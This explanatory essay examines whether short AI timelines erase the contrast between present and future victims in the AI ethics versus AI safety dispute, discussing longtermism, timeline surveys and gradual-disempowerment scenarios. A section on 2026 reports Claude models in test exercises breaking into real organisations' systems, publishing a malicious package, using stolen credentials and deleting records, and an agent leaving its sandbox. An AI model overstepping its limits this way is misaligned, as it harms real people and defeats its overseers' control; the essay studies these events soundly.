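# Do short AI timelines dissolve the contrast between present and future victims of AI?

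## How AI risk came to be framed as present versus future

AI ethics and AI safety are research and advocacy communities that worry about artificial intelligence for different reasons. People in AI ethics work on the harms of systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation and the concentration of power. People in AI safety work on severe risks from more advanced systems, including the risk that humans lose control of them. Some researchers belong to both communities, but since about 2016 prominent members of each have argued in public over which problems deserve attention first.

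Commentators often describe the argument over AI risk as a choice between people whom AI harms today and future victims, many of them not yet born. That description fits badly if a catastrophe could come within a few years, because most of its victims would be people now alive. Whether that possibility removes the contrast depends on several ideas that both sides tend to conflate.

### Terms the dispute turns on

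An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2002 and defined it narrowly. Torres (2021) points out in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, a hostile essay in the magazine Current Affairs, that Bostrom classed even the breakdown of global civilisation as "a potentially recoverable setback" if it was not existential. People would still die in such a breakdown, so someone who cares only about the living has reason to worry about a wider class of AI disasters than the existential ones.

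A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, best given as a probability distribution. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) drew on surveys of AI researchers. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online study guide to the book, the researchers' median estimates were a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. A "short" timeline is one of about ten years or less.

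Conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe given that somebody builds AI of the stated capability. Bostrom's surveys also covered something close to this. According to Dafoe and Russell's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a reply to one of Bostrom's critics, more than half of the respondents among the 100 most-cited AI researchers saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". "On balance bad" includes many outcomes short of catastrophe. The overall risk is the conditional risk multiplied by the probability that such AI is built. Someone who gives a 40% chance to such AI arriving within ten years, and a 10% chance to catastrophe if it does, gives a 4% chance to catastrophe from AI built in that period. A critic can dispute either estimate, but disputing one takes different evidence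 from disputing the other.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. It usually rests on an impersonal view, under which the value of possible future lives counts no matter who would live them. Under a person-affecting view, outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people, here taken to be the people who exist now.

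Torres illustrates the difference with two buttons, adapted from a calculation by the longtermist philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. One button saves a million living people. The other slightly raises the chance that 10¹⁴ future people come to exist. Greaves and MacAskill's figure for the change is a reduction of one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, in the near-term risk of extinction. Multiplying 10⁻⁸ by 10¹⁴ gives a million lives, so on their view the buttons are worth the same. A person-affecting view doesn't count the 10¹⁴ future people, but it does count the 10⁻⁸ smaller chance of death for each of roughly eight billion living people, which is about 80 lives. Torres's version of the example leaves out this smaller benefit.

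Time discounting means counting a harm for less because it comes later. At 3% a year, a death fifty years away counts for about 23% of a death today, and a death five years away counts for about 86%. Discounting can give a different answer from a person-affecting view, though people sometimes confuse the two. If a child alive now dies from an AI failure in fifty years, that death counts in full on the person-affecting view but for less than a quarter under the 3% discount.

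Finally, moral weight is how much a given harm to a given person counts, apart from how likely the harm is. Two people may agree that a courtroom risk score wrongly labels a fifth of defendants as dangerous but disagree about how bad that is, because one of them thinks errors that follow racial lines are worse than the same number scattered at random. Forecasting or measuring the error rate would not resolve their disagreement.

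### Distant machines and deployed systems

Worry about machines beyond human control is nearly as old as AI research. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to early researchers such as I. J. Good, who warned in 1965 of an "intelligence explosion". When the early predictions failed, most researchers turned to narrow, practical systems and came to regard talk of human-level AI as faintly disreputable. *Superintelligence* and the celebrities who took up its theme made the subject respectable again, but without giving a date for human-level AI. Summarising expert opinion at the time, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) reported that leading AI scientists strongly expected machines able to do most human jobs sometime this century, but thought it very hard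 to say when.

*There is a blind spot in AI research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016), published in *Nature*, was part of a backlash against fears about the future impacts of AI. It argued that these fears were distracting researchers from "the real risks of deployed systems". This is an early form of the distraction claim, that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention and resources away from existing harms. Crawford and Calo cited several such harms. A scoring tool that judges used to estimate the risk of reoffending mistakenly flagged black defendants at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Chicago's algorithmic list of people likely to be involved in a shooting made the people on it more likely to be targeted by police and did not reduce crime. A hospital model advised doctors to send home pneumonia patients with asthma, because asthmatics had always gone straight to intensive care and therefore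 rarely appeared in the records the model learned from.

Crawford and Calo complained that institutions were already using these systems on people, with no agreed method for assessing the effects, while the public debated hypothetical scenarios. None of this is an argument about when the victims live.

The argument about dates came from a different source, Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for AI. He wanted to show that experts did not share Bostrom's fears. In March 2016 the main American association of AI researchers asked 193 of its fellows, on his behalf, when we would achieve superintelligence, defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records the 80 replies. No respondent expected superintelligence within a decade, six (7.5%) expected it in ten to 25 years, 54 (about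 two thirds) chose "more than 25 years", and 20 thought it would never come.

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years off as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that few experts saw a threat to humanity.

Dafoe and Russell replied that the survey did not address Bostrom's argument. Bostrom had written that it was "no part of the argument" of his book that a breakthrough was near. Russell had taken Etzioni's survey and ticked "more than 25 years", and Bostrom thought the median dates in his own surveys left too little room for late arrival, yet both were worried. Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, not how dangerous it would be, so in the terms above he had drawn a conclusion about conditional risk from data on timelines. Dafoe and Russell added that by the same logic governments should ignore the worst of climate change. They also distrusted confident dismissals,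 citing the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called atomic energy "moonshine" in 1933. Within a day, Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

The parties to the best-known early clash over AI timelines disagreed little about dates. Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, reports that Etzioni told a journalist the same year that malevolent AI was a reasonable thing to think about over fifty or a hundred years, but he did not find it urgent. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, concluded that the disagreement was mostly about how important and tractable it was to work on the problem now.

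The survey also could not distinguish present victims from future ones, because the answer "More than 25 years" covered both 2045 and 2500. A catastrophe in 2045 would mostly harm people who were already alive when the survey was taken, but according to Carmichael, many respondents would have chosen "several centuries" if the form had offered it.

### What the early defence rested on

Early advocates of AI safety defended their concern without relying on short timelines, so they needed other reasons to act early. They had at least two. One was that the problem might take a long time to solve. Dafoe and Russell thought it was hard enough that work should begin well in advance, much as one would want to work out reactor safety before building the reactor. This reason doesn't depend on any special view about people not yet born.

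Baum explains the other reason as an extension of equality. If all human lives matter equally, then arguably future lives do too, and there could be vastly more of them. On this reasoning, transformative AI deserves attention even if the chance of it is small and it is centuries away. Baum acknowledges that this can look harsh. Racial bias in sentencing may have little effect on the very long run, so the same principle of equality that makes the bias wrong also makes it a lower priority. Critics who saw AI safety as a philosophy about future generations had grounds for that view.

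Baum named the two camps "presentists" and "futurists", and the labels helped establish the idea that the dispute was about time. They also grouped together people with very different views. Baum's presentists included Crawford, who objected to what AI was doing to disadvantaged groups, and engineers such as Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The futurists included people who feared superintelligence and people who were keen to build it. The AI ethics community corresponds to only part of Baum's presentist camp. An engineer who ignores superintelligence because it seems too speculative might change course after seeing a convincing forecast, but it is less clear that Crawford would.

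Several writers then tried to close the gap. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, described "two seemingly separate communities" and called the perceived disconnect a mistake, since policies and collaborations formed over today's issues could shape long-term outcomes. Prunkl and Whittlestone argued that "near-term" and "long-term" combined four separate dimensions. They also noted that people can hold the same priority for different reasons. A group might work on current systems because it wants to help people alive today, because it expects advanced AI to be far off, or because it thinks today's problems are as high-stakes as any future ones. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, suggested that people also differ in how probable a danger must be before it justifies far-reaching action, so two researchers with the same forecasts could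 still disagree about whether to act.

In an essay published the same year, Torres instead made the contrast a moral accusation. Torres, a philosopher who had spent time at one of the research centres concerned, argued that longtermism reduces morality to a numbers game in which the suffering of actual people counts for almost nothing against astronomical numbers of possible people, and that it gives the rich an excuse to neglect poverty and climate change. This is a forceful objection to the strongest longtermist arithmetic, but a weaker account of why anyone would fear AI. Torres quotes Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major funder of this work, as saying that superintelligence could pose an existential risk "in the next 10 or 50 years", a forecast under which the people at risk would include most of the essay's readers.

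### The letters of 2023

The dispute reached a wide audience in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March, called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, and eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", but it made no appeal to the interests of unborn generations.

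Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied to the letter, which had cited their well-known critique of large language models, informally called *Stochastic Parrots*. They treated the letter as a longtermist document, writing that its hypothetical risks "are the focus of a dangerous ideology called longtermism" (quoted in *Ethicists fire back at AI pause letter*, 2023). The summary of *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, describes the harms from AI as "real and present" and attributes them to the acts of people and corporations. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't ..."

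The Future of Life Institute's response, *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and damage to labour as harms that also needed work, and called the challenges "not mutually exclusive". It also stated the assumption that AI could match the best humans at almost any task, "and sooner than many expected". Seven years earlier, Dafoe and Russell had stressed that nobody was claiming that advanced AI was imminent, but a leading safety organisation was now at least leaning towards that claim.

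Critics of warnings about extinction from AI continued to place that danger in the future. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two Oxford professors, wrote in May that the risks of AI were "real and here now, not in a science fiction future". Two weeks later, the heads of the main AI companies and prominent scientists signed a one-sentence statement, published with the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a response on the website fast.ai, argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once. It thus judged their sincerity by whether they acted as if the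 danger were imminent. This is a fair challenge to the executives, but a person can think a danger is urgent without expecting it to arrive with the next model.

In June the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argued that doomsday talk encourages competition between nations, weakens the case for regulating technology firms, and lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. All three claims could be true even if the catastrophe were five years off, so the editorial's case mostly did not depend on timing. Price and Connelly (2023) replied in *Nature and the Machines* that some critics wanted to push existential risk aside "or into the distant future", and so treated its distance as something the critics had assumed.

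Not everyone chose between present and future harms. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reports that Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, endorsed the view that both present-day harms and uncertain hazards "on the horizon" warranted urgent attention. She was sharing a statement on AI harms that Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind had signed.

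### Three questions

An AI catastrophe can matter to someone who counts only people now alive, even if they reject longtermism, but only if there is a large enough chance of it happening within those people's lifetimes and some prospect of reducing that chance.

Even if the answer is yes, the contrast between present and future victims fails only if that answer holds for the risks and policies the two communities actually argue over, including any that would mainly harm later generations. It must also hold while timelines remain uncertain.

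Even if the contrast between present and future victims fails, AI ethics and AI safety seem to disagree about more than when dangerous AI will arrive and how likely it is to go wrong. Much of what Mitchell, Crawford and the editors of *Nature* wrote was about who holds power over AI systems and who is already harmed by them, so a shared set of forecasts would probably not end the dispute.

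## What "present" and "future" can mean in this dispute

A risk from AI can count as "future" because nobody has built the system yet, because the harm would come later, because the harm is uncertain, or because the people it would hurt have not been born. A short timeline changes only some of these, so it may remove only part of the contrast between present and future victims.

### Four dimensions and a fifth question

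Prunkl and Whittlestone found writers switching between these meanings within a single definition. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for instance, defined near-term issues by date, as those society is grappling with today, but long-term issues by level of technology, as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced.

The four dimensions they proposed instead are all matters of degree:

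- **Capabilities:** whether to focus on current AI systems or on much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether to focus on immediate effects on society or on effects much further into the future.
- **Certainty:** whether to focus on well-understood problems or on speculative ones.
- **Extremity:** whether to consider harms of every size or give priority to those that may be especially large.

A short timeline means dangerous capabilities arrive sooner, but they are no less advanced. It does weaken the objection, described by Stix and Maas, that research on future systems is wasted now because those systems will differ so much from today's. Systems five years away will probably resemble current ones more than systems fifty years away would.

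Short timelines also bring the start of the harm closer, more or less by definition, but they don't change how long it lasts. A permanent loss of human control that began in 2031, for example, would still be going on in 2531. Stix and Maas treat duration as a separate source of disagreement, because people who focus on the long term may discount today's problems if they expect the effects to fade or larger changes to overwhelm them.

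A short timeline also doesn't make the harm certain. Suppose a forecaster used to give even odds that some dangerous level of AI would arrive by 2060, and now gives even odds that it will arrive by 2032. If the forecaster still thinks such AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe from AI built by 2032 is 5%, which is alarming but far from certain. Earlier arrival might raise the 10% figure by leaving less time for safety work, but that claim needs its own evidence. The scale of the harm hardly changes either. A disaster that killed everyone would kill somewhat fewer people in 2032 than in 2060, but only because the world's population is still growing.

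Prunkl and Whittlestone suspected that a central cause of the division between the two communities was the tension between working on extreme problems and working on problems that are certain. If they were right, shorter timelines leave that cause largely unchanged.

Their scheme does not treat whether the victims already exist as a separate question. They mention a special duty to people alive today only as one of several points of moral disagreement that might explain people's priorities, alongside whether the worst off should come first. The question should be separate because the date of a harm doesn't determine whether its victims are alive today. A harm three years from now can fall on a child who has not yet been conceived.

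A short timeline makes the most difference here, though it doesn't have to be very short. If a catastrophe kills everyone on Earth N years from now, the victims who are alive today are those older than N when it happens. They form a majority as long as N is less than the world's median age at the time. The median age is now about 31 and rising, so a catastrophe thirty years away would still kill mostly people who are already alive. For a catastrophe eight years away, their share is close to nine in ten. Roughly 130 million babies are born each year, so only about a billion of the nearly nine billion people alive then would be under eight.

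This calculation leaves out the people who would have been born later if the catastrophe had not happened. Calling them victims already takes a side, because they never exist. On an impersonal view, their absence is a loss, and the loss is at least as large if extinction comes in eight years as if it comes in thirty. A short timeline therefore gives people who care only about the living a reason to worry, without removing the reason longtermists already had.

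### Three hard cases

| | Biased welfare system | Catastrophe in eight years | Slow loss of human influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI involved | Current | Much more advanced | Current at first, more advanced later |
| When the harm falls | From now, for decades | On or around one date | Over years or decades, with no single date |
| Certainty | High for the direct harm, lower for later effects | Disputed | Disputed |
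| Scale | One country's claimants and their families | Up to everyone | Up to everyone |
| Do the victims exist now? | Many do, some do not | Most do | Depends on the pace |
| What a short timeline changes | Perhaps how much the later effects matter | The date, and the share of victims now alive | When it starts, but not necessarily when the worst comes |

In an imaginary but ordinary welfare system, the government buys software that scores claimants for fraud, and the software wrongly flags people from one minority more often than others. Officials stop payments to the people flagged. Some families fall into debt or lose their homes, and some of the children leave school early. Fifteen years later, those children have children of their own, who grow up poorer than they otherwise would have. Prunkl and Whittlestone raise this possibility in general terms when they ask whether injustices from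 current algorithms could have "very long-lasting and irreversible consequences" for inequality.

People call the harm from software that wrongly cuts off families' payments "present" because the software is already running and its errors can be measured. Some of the victims may not have been born yet, and it would be odd for anyone in AI ethics to leave out the families' grandchildren. Someone who expects advanced AI within a few years might still give harm in later decades less weight, because they expect much bigger upheavals by then. But that wouldn't reduce the harm to families who lose their payments this year.

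The catastrophe in eight years kills many people, including a person who is now 30 and a child who will be born in two years. They die on the same day, from the same cause, aged 38 and 6. Their deaths do not differ on any of Prunkl and Whittlestone's dimensions, and time discounting treats them alike. Only a person-affecting view limited to people who exist now distinguishes them, because it counts the adult and excludes the child.

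That verdict is hard to defend, and it will change within two years, when the child exists and the same view counts that death in full, even though the danger is the same. The puzzle makes little practical difference to an argument from short timelines, because excluding everyone not yet born removes only about one victim in nine. It would remove most of the victims of a catastrophe sixty years away.

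### Catastrophe without a date

Talk of timelines tends to suggest a single event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh 2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis, in which existential risk from AI is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that leads to extinction or an unrecoverable decline. The alternative, accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse.

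Under the decisive hypothesis, one superintelligent system causes the catastrophe. Its effects spread quickly because so much infrastructure is connected to it, and nothing checks its growing power. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems each do local damage, which spreads through particular parts of society, such as finance or the media. These separate problems make one another worse until society collapses from a shock it would once have absorbed.

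Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has eroded trust in governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Weakened financial markets crash, disinformation hinders attempts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

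Nearly everything in this story before the blackout is already a concern in AI ethics. Kasirzadeh concludes that it is unsound to treat social and existential risks as separate. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, did so in a 2023 interview when he distinguished his worries from Timnit Gebru's. If the accumulative hypothesis is right, some work on present harms also helps prevent catastrophe. But Kasirzadeh accepts that not all social risks have existential implications. The biased welfare system might contribute to a collapse by damaging trust in government, but it would be wrong even if it didn't.

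Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or permanently losing its prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 demonstrated when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread across the world quickly, but weaker evidence that the damage could be permanent, because much of ordinary life resumed within a few years.

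Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a related danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* that does not require a final shock. They start by observing that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well, partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need employees, whose wages make them customers.

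If AI can do people's work better or more cheaply, competition pushes firms and governments to use it, and they depend less on people. Voting and consumer choice may continue but have less influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which need less tax from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Using one institution to correct another can also backfire. A government that taxes AI profits to support people without jobs may protect their incomes, but it gains power over a population that now relies on it. All of this can happen without any AI system seeking power or any single technical breakthrough triggering it.

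They distinguish two degrees of disempowerment, relative and absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today, through investments or public payments, but have less and less control over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials.

This makes it hard to say whether the victims already exist. People now alive might live through the relative stage and benefit materially, while the deprivation falls on people born later. The living would still lose a say in how their societies run, which someone who values self-government will count as a serious harm, though someone who counts only deaths and incomes may see almost no harm to them. So a short timeline for AI capabilities is not enough to show that the main victims of gradual disempowerment would be people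 now alive. The process would also have to be quick, and it could be. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 put a 40% probability on a gradual handover of control falling between 2030 and 2040, with the last humans dying between 2040 and 2050. On those dates, most of the victims would already be alive.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk with many agents and no single defining event. A forecaster can estimate when AI will reach some level of capability, or track a measure such as AI's share of economic output, which Kulveit and colleagues want economists to record, but neither gives the date of the catastrophe. The point at which the loss becomes irreversible might pass without anyone noticing.

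Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that events would follow either path so smoothly. Jedlička argues that both accounts include the feedback that makes things worse but omit the feedback that would slow or reverse the process, such as mass political opposition. How people respond to AI will depend on what they think it means for them, and the mere expectation of its arrival could cause major social conflict, so the future might branch, reverse or jump.

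The criticism is partly fair, because neither account devotes much space to organised resistance. But Kasirzadeh's accumulative path allows for local recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues ask why people would not notice the process and stop it. They answer that companies with growing economic power would use it to shape policy and public opinion, and that states with AI-powered security forces could prevent protest. They also think people can still intervene. Jedlička's argument is a good reason to be less confident in any particular path and to widen the range of dates, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

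### How the boundary has moved

The journalist Kelsey Piper remarked in September 2026 that the harms people call "real", as opposed to AI catastrophe, have changed. In 2016, Crawford and Calo's examples of real risks were a courtroom risk score, a police list and a hospital model. Lennard's 2026 opinion piece for The Intercept, *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, makes a similar distraction claim, but the harms in its summary are data centres and "AI war machines".

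Two lists by different writers can't establish that a whole community has changed its concerns. Prunkl and Whittlestone's examples of near-term issues in 2020 already included autonomous weapons, along with privacy, algorithmic bias and accidents involving self-driving cars, but not data centres. The lists differ partly because the industry has grown, and a harm that was small or hypothetical ten years ago may now be easy to observe. "Real" in this sense describes a harm's status at the time of writing, so a harm can become real without changing in kind.

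Something similar happened in 2026 to one of AI safety's own concerns. In July OpenAI disclosed that an agent it was testing had left its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and on 30 July reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. All three happened during exercises that required Claude to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

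In September Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth incident and described what the models had done. Claude Mythos 5 used a disposable email address to register with PyPI, the main public library of Python code, and uploaded a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

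Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. It then re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned about the evidence in a biased way and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

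This is a company's assessment of its own products, and METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate. But the configuration mistake cannot be the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

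On each of the five questions, these incidents fall on the "present" side. The systems existed, the harm was immediate, nobody doubts that it happened, it was small compared with a catastrophe, and the victims were existing organisations and people. Yet AI safety researchers had long warned about this kind of failure, in which a capable system pursues its assigned goal past limits its makers thought they had set.

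People still disagree about what kind of failure it was. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, on the security company Sophos's blog, treats the incidents mainly as failures of containment. Gebru, whom Moskovitz (2026) quotes in a social media post, compares talk of models going rogue to asking why a bridge decided to collapse. These readings are compatible with Anthropic's, because the open connection made the break-ins possible and the models' conduct determined what happened next.

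It is harder to say whether the failures of existing systems are small-scale examples of the problems that more advanced AI will cause, a question Stix and Maas raised in 2021. The incidents give both sides better evidence, but someone could accept every detail of Anthropic's account and still think catastrophe is unlikely.

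## The argument from short timelines, premise by premise

The argument that an AI catastrophe threatens people now alive has four premises:

1. An AI catastrophe could come within years or a few decades.
2. It would kill most of the people alive at the time, and most of those people are alive now.
3. Its probability is not negligible.
4. The death of a living person counts the same whether it happens this year or in ten years.

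The first three premises are factual and the fourth is moral. People use them to support conclusions of very different strength, some of which need additional premises.

### What each conclusion needs

The most modest conclusion, that AI catastrophe matters even if only living people count, would hold even if all four premises were much weaker. A disaster that killed one person in ten would still kill hundreds of millions of living people, and one that came in forty years would still happen while most of today's children were alive. Someone who gave a death in ten years half the weight of a death today would still have reason to worry.

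The argument needs further premises to show that the contrast between present and future victims fails. People now alive must make up most of the victims of the catastrophes that researchers in AI ethics and AI safety debate, including slow ones. Most of the risk must also come early. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of dangerous AI by 2052 leaves a 50% chance that it comes later or never, and a catastrophe in 2090 would mostly kill people not yet born. Even if both premises hold, the contrast can remain in people's motives, because longtermists may still act mainly for the sake of later generations.

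The strongest conclusion is that the two communities disagree only about probabilities and dates. This conclusion needs a fifth premise, that no other moral difference divides them. People seldom state this premise, and the other four don't support it. Two people can agree that there is a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2036, and that a death then counts as much as a death now, but disagree about whether a government should end a known injustice before it spends money on an uncertain danger.

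### From a better pitch to a claim about facts

The argument developed in and around effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. By 2022 the movement often introduced AI risk through longtermism. Several writers, most of whom were asking how to explain the danger to newcomers, thought this was a mistake.

In February 2022, Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, argued in *Post 45* that newcomers to the movement didn't need to hear about future generations (Nanda, 2022). He argued that two factual claims would justify most of what the movement was doing: that AI had at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and that pandemics, especially engineered ones, had at least a 0.1% chance. If extinction came soon, a 1% chance of it would amount to about 80 million expected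 deaths among the eight billion people now living.

Nanda wanted to leave out moral views that he did not hold himself. He was vaguely sympathetic to person-affecting views, gave people now alive much more weight than people in the distant future, and thought this made no important difference to what he should do. He put the chance of extinction from AI at 10–20%. He argued that AI catastrophe matters to people who care mainly about the living, but wrote that someone could accept his arguments and still reasonably think climate change, global poverty or factory farming was a bigger problem.

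Two months later, the blogger Scott Alexander made a similar case on the movement's main forum in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022). He started from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who gave a 10% chance of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. He wrote that AI with the wrong goals "might kill you and everyone you know", and argued that this was a better opening than a question about descendants in the year 30,000. Most victims of a catastrophe in 2031 would already have been alive when Alexander wrote, as would a modest majority of victims in 2052.

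Alexander also claimed that longtermism rarely leads to different decisions from "thoughtful short-termism". He had to construct an exception, in which a donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or remove a 1% risk of a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, so someone who counts only the living should be indifferent. A longtermist would prefer to prevent the war, because the war would also prevent all later generations from existing. Alexander doubted that real donors ever face such a choice. His recommendation was about public communication, and he added that philosophers who are motivated by longtermism should say so.

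William MacAskill, whose book defending longtermism was about to come out, replied in the comments. He agreed that catastrophic risks would deserve far more effort "even if everyone only cared about the next 20 years". But he did not think longtermists and people focused on the near term agree on what is best to do, and he thought any agreement was fragile. He compared Alexander's approach to telling people to eat less meat for their health, which might lead them to replace beef with chicken. Someone who takes up AI safety for fear of dying soon might drop it if AI progress slows. They might also overlook the danger that a well-controlled AI could permanently entrench bad values, or decide that AI's benefits to people alive today are worth the risk.

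In each of MacAskill's examples, two people could agree on the facts and still want different things because one counts future generations and the other doesn't. Short timelines can lead such people to want the same things for a while without changing their values. Other commenters on Alexander's post noticed a similar split over pandemics. If only people alive today count, a disease that kills 99% of people is almost as bad as one that kills everyone, but a longtermist has much more reason to build refuges for the last 1%.

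The journalist Matthew Yglesias (2022) came closer to saying that the whole dispute is factual. In *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, published that August, he wrote that there was "nothing philosophically controversial" about giving high priority to preventing a likely extinction in the near term, and that the controversial part was the prediction. He asked readers to imagine that somebody working on mosquito nets discovers a new malaria parasite that is very likely to wipe out humanity within the lifetimes of people now alive. That person would need to convince others that the parasite was real, but not convert them to the view of charity that had led to the discovery.

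The analogy is a good answer to the idea that only a longtermist could fear AI. It is less useful in the dispute with AI ethics, because nobody builds or profits from malaria parasites. Yglesias was writing about longtermists and people who find them strange, and his example leaves out the questions of power and responsibility that Crawford, Gebru and other critics of AI companies care about most. The example also assumes that extinction is very likely. If the probability were 1%, people who all value their own lives may disagree about how much to give up to avoid it. Yglesias mostly declined to rank AI against other causes. He argued that he could do little about AI beyond writing the occasional column, whereas he could easily give money to global health.

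Two years later, Seth Herd returned to the question of persuasion in a LessWrong post, *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist* (2024). Herd argued that most people barely care about possibilities even twenty years away, so arguments about AI risk should focus on the near term. Herd had also noticed that people would start by saying that advanced AI wouldn't kill anyone, then gradually reveal that they thought so mainly because they didn't expect such AI in their lifetimes. If that is common, some apparent disagreement about how dangerous advanced AI would be is really disagreement about timelines. But Herd offered no survey, admitted that this doesn't explain all scepticism, and was describing sceptics in general rather than critics from AI ethics.

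### The 41% estimate

In July 2022, a pseudonymous poster on the Effective Altruism Forum who worked on AI risk applied the argument to his own life. He was a 23-year-old man living in the UK, and he estimated that if he died within the next 30 years, there was a 41% chance that AI would be the cause.

The calculation has three inputs. Cotra's forecast gives the chance that the relevant kind of AI arrives in each year. A report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives the risk if it does arrive, which the post took to be 7.9%. UK life tables give a young man's chance of dying each year from any cause, which the post loosely calls natural causes. Cotra's forecast put the chance of such AI by 2052 at about 50%, and half of 7.9% is just under 4%, close to the post's figure of 3.7% for death from AI. The life tables give 5.3% over the same period. AI therefore accounts for 41% of the combined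 9.0%.

The man's estimated chance of dying because of AI was therefore 3.7%. The 41% is AI's share of his total risk, and it is high mainly because few men die between 23 and 53. The share moves a long way when the inputs change:

| Change to the 2022 estimate | Death from AI within 30 years | Death from other causes | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 5.3% | 41% |
| Conditional risk of 1% | 0.5% | 5.3% | 8% |
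| Half the chance that such AI arrives in time | 1.9% | 5.3% | 26% |
| Conditional risk of 25% | 11.7% | 5.3% | 69% |
| Nuclear war added to the other causes | 3.7% | 11.0% | 25% |
| An older person with a 50% risk from other causes | 3.7% | 50% | 7% |

The 25% in the fourth row was the writer's rough guess at the conditional risk. He also expected AI to arrive earlier than Cotra did, which would raise the share further. The row for nuclear war uses a commenter's assumptions of a 0.39% annual chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia and a 50% chance that a given Briton would die in it. Over 30 years that comes to about 5.7%, more than all the causes in the life tables combined. The writer conceded the point but added that the last row slightly overstates AI's share, because an older person might die of something else before dangerous AI arrives.

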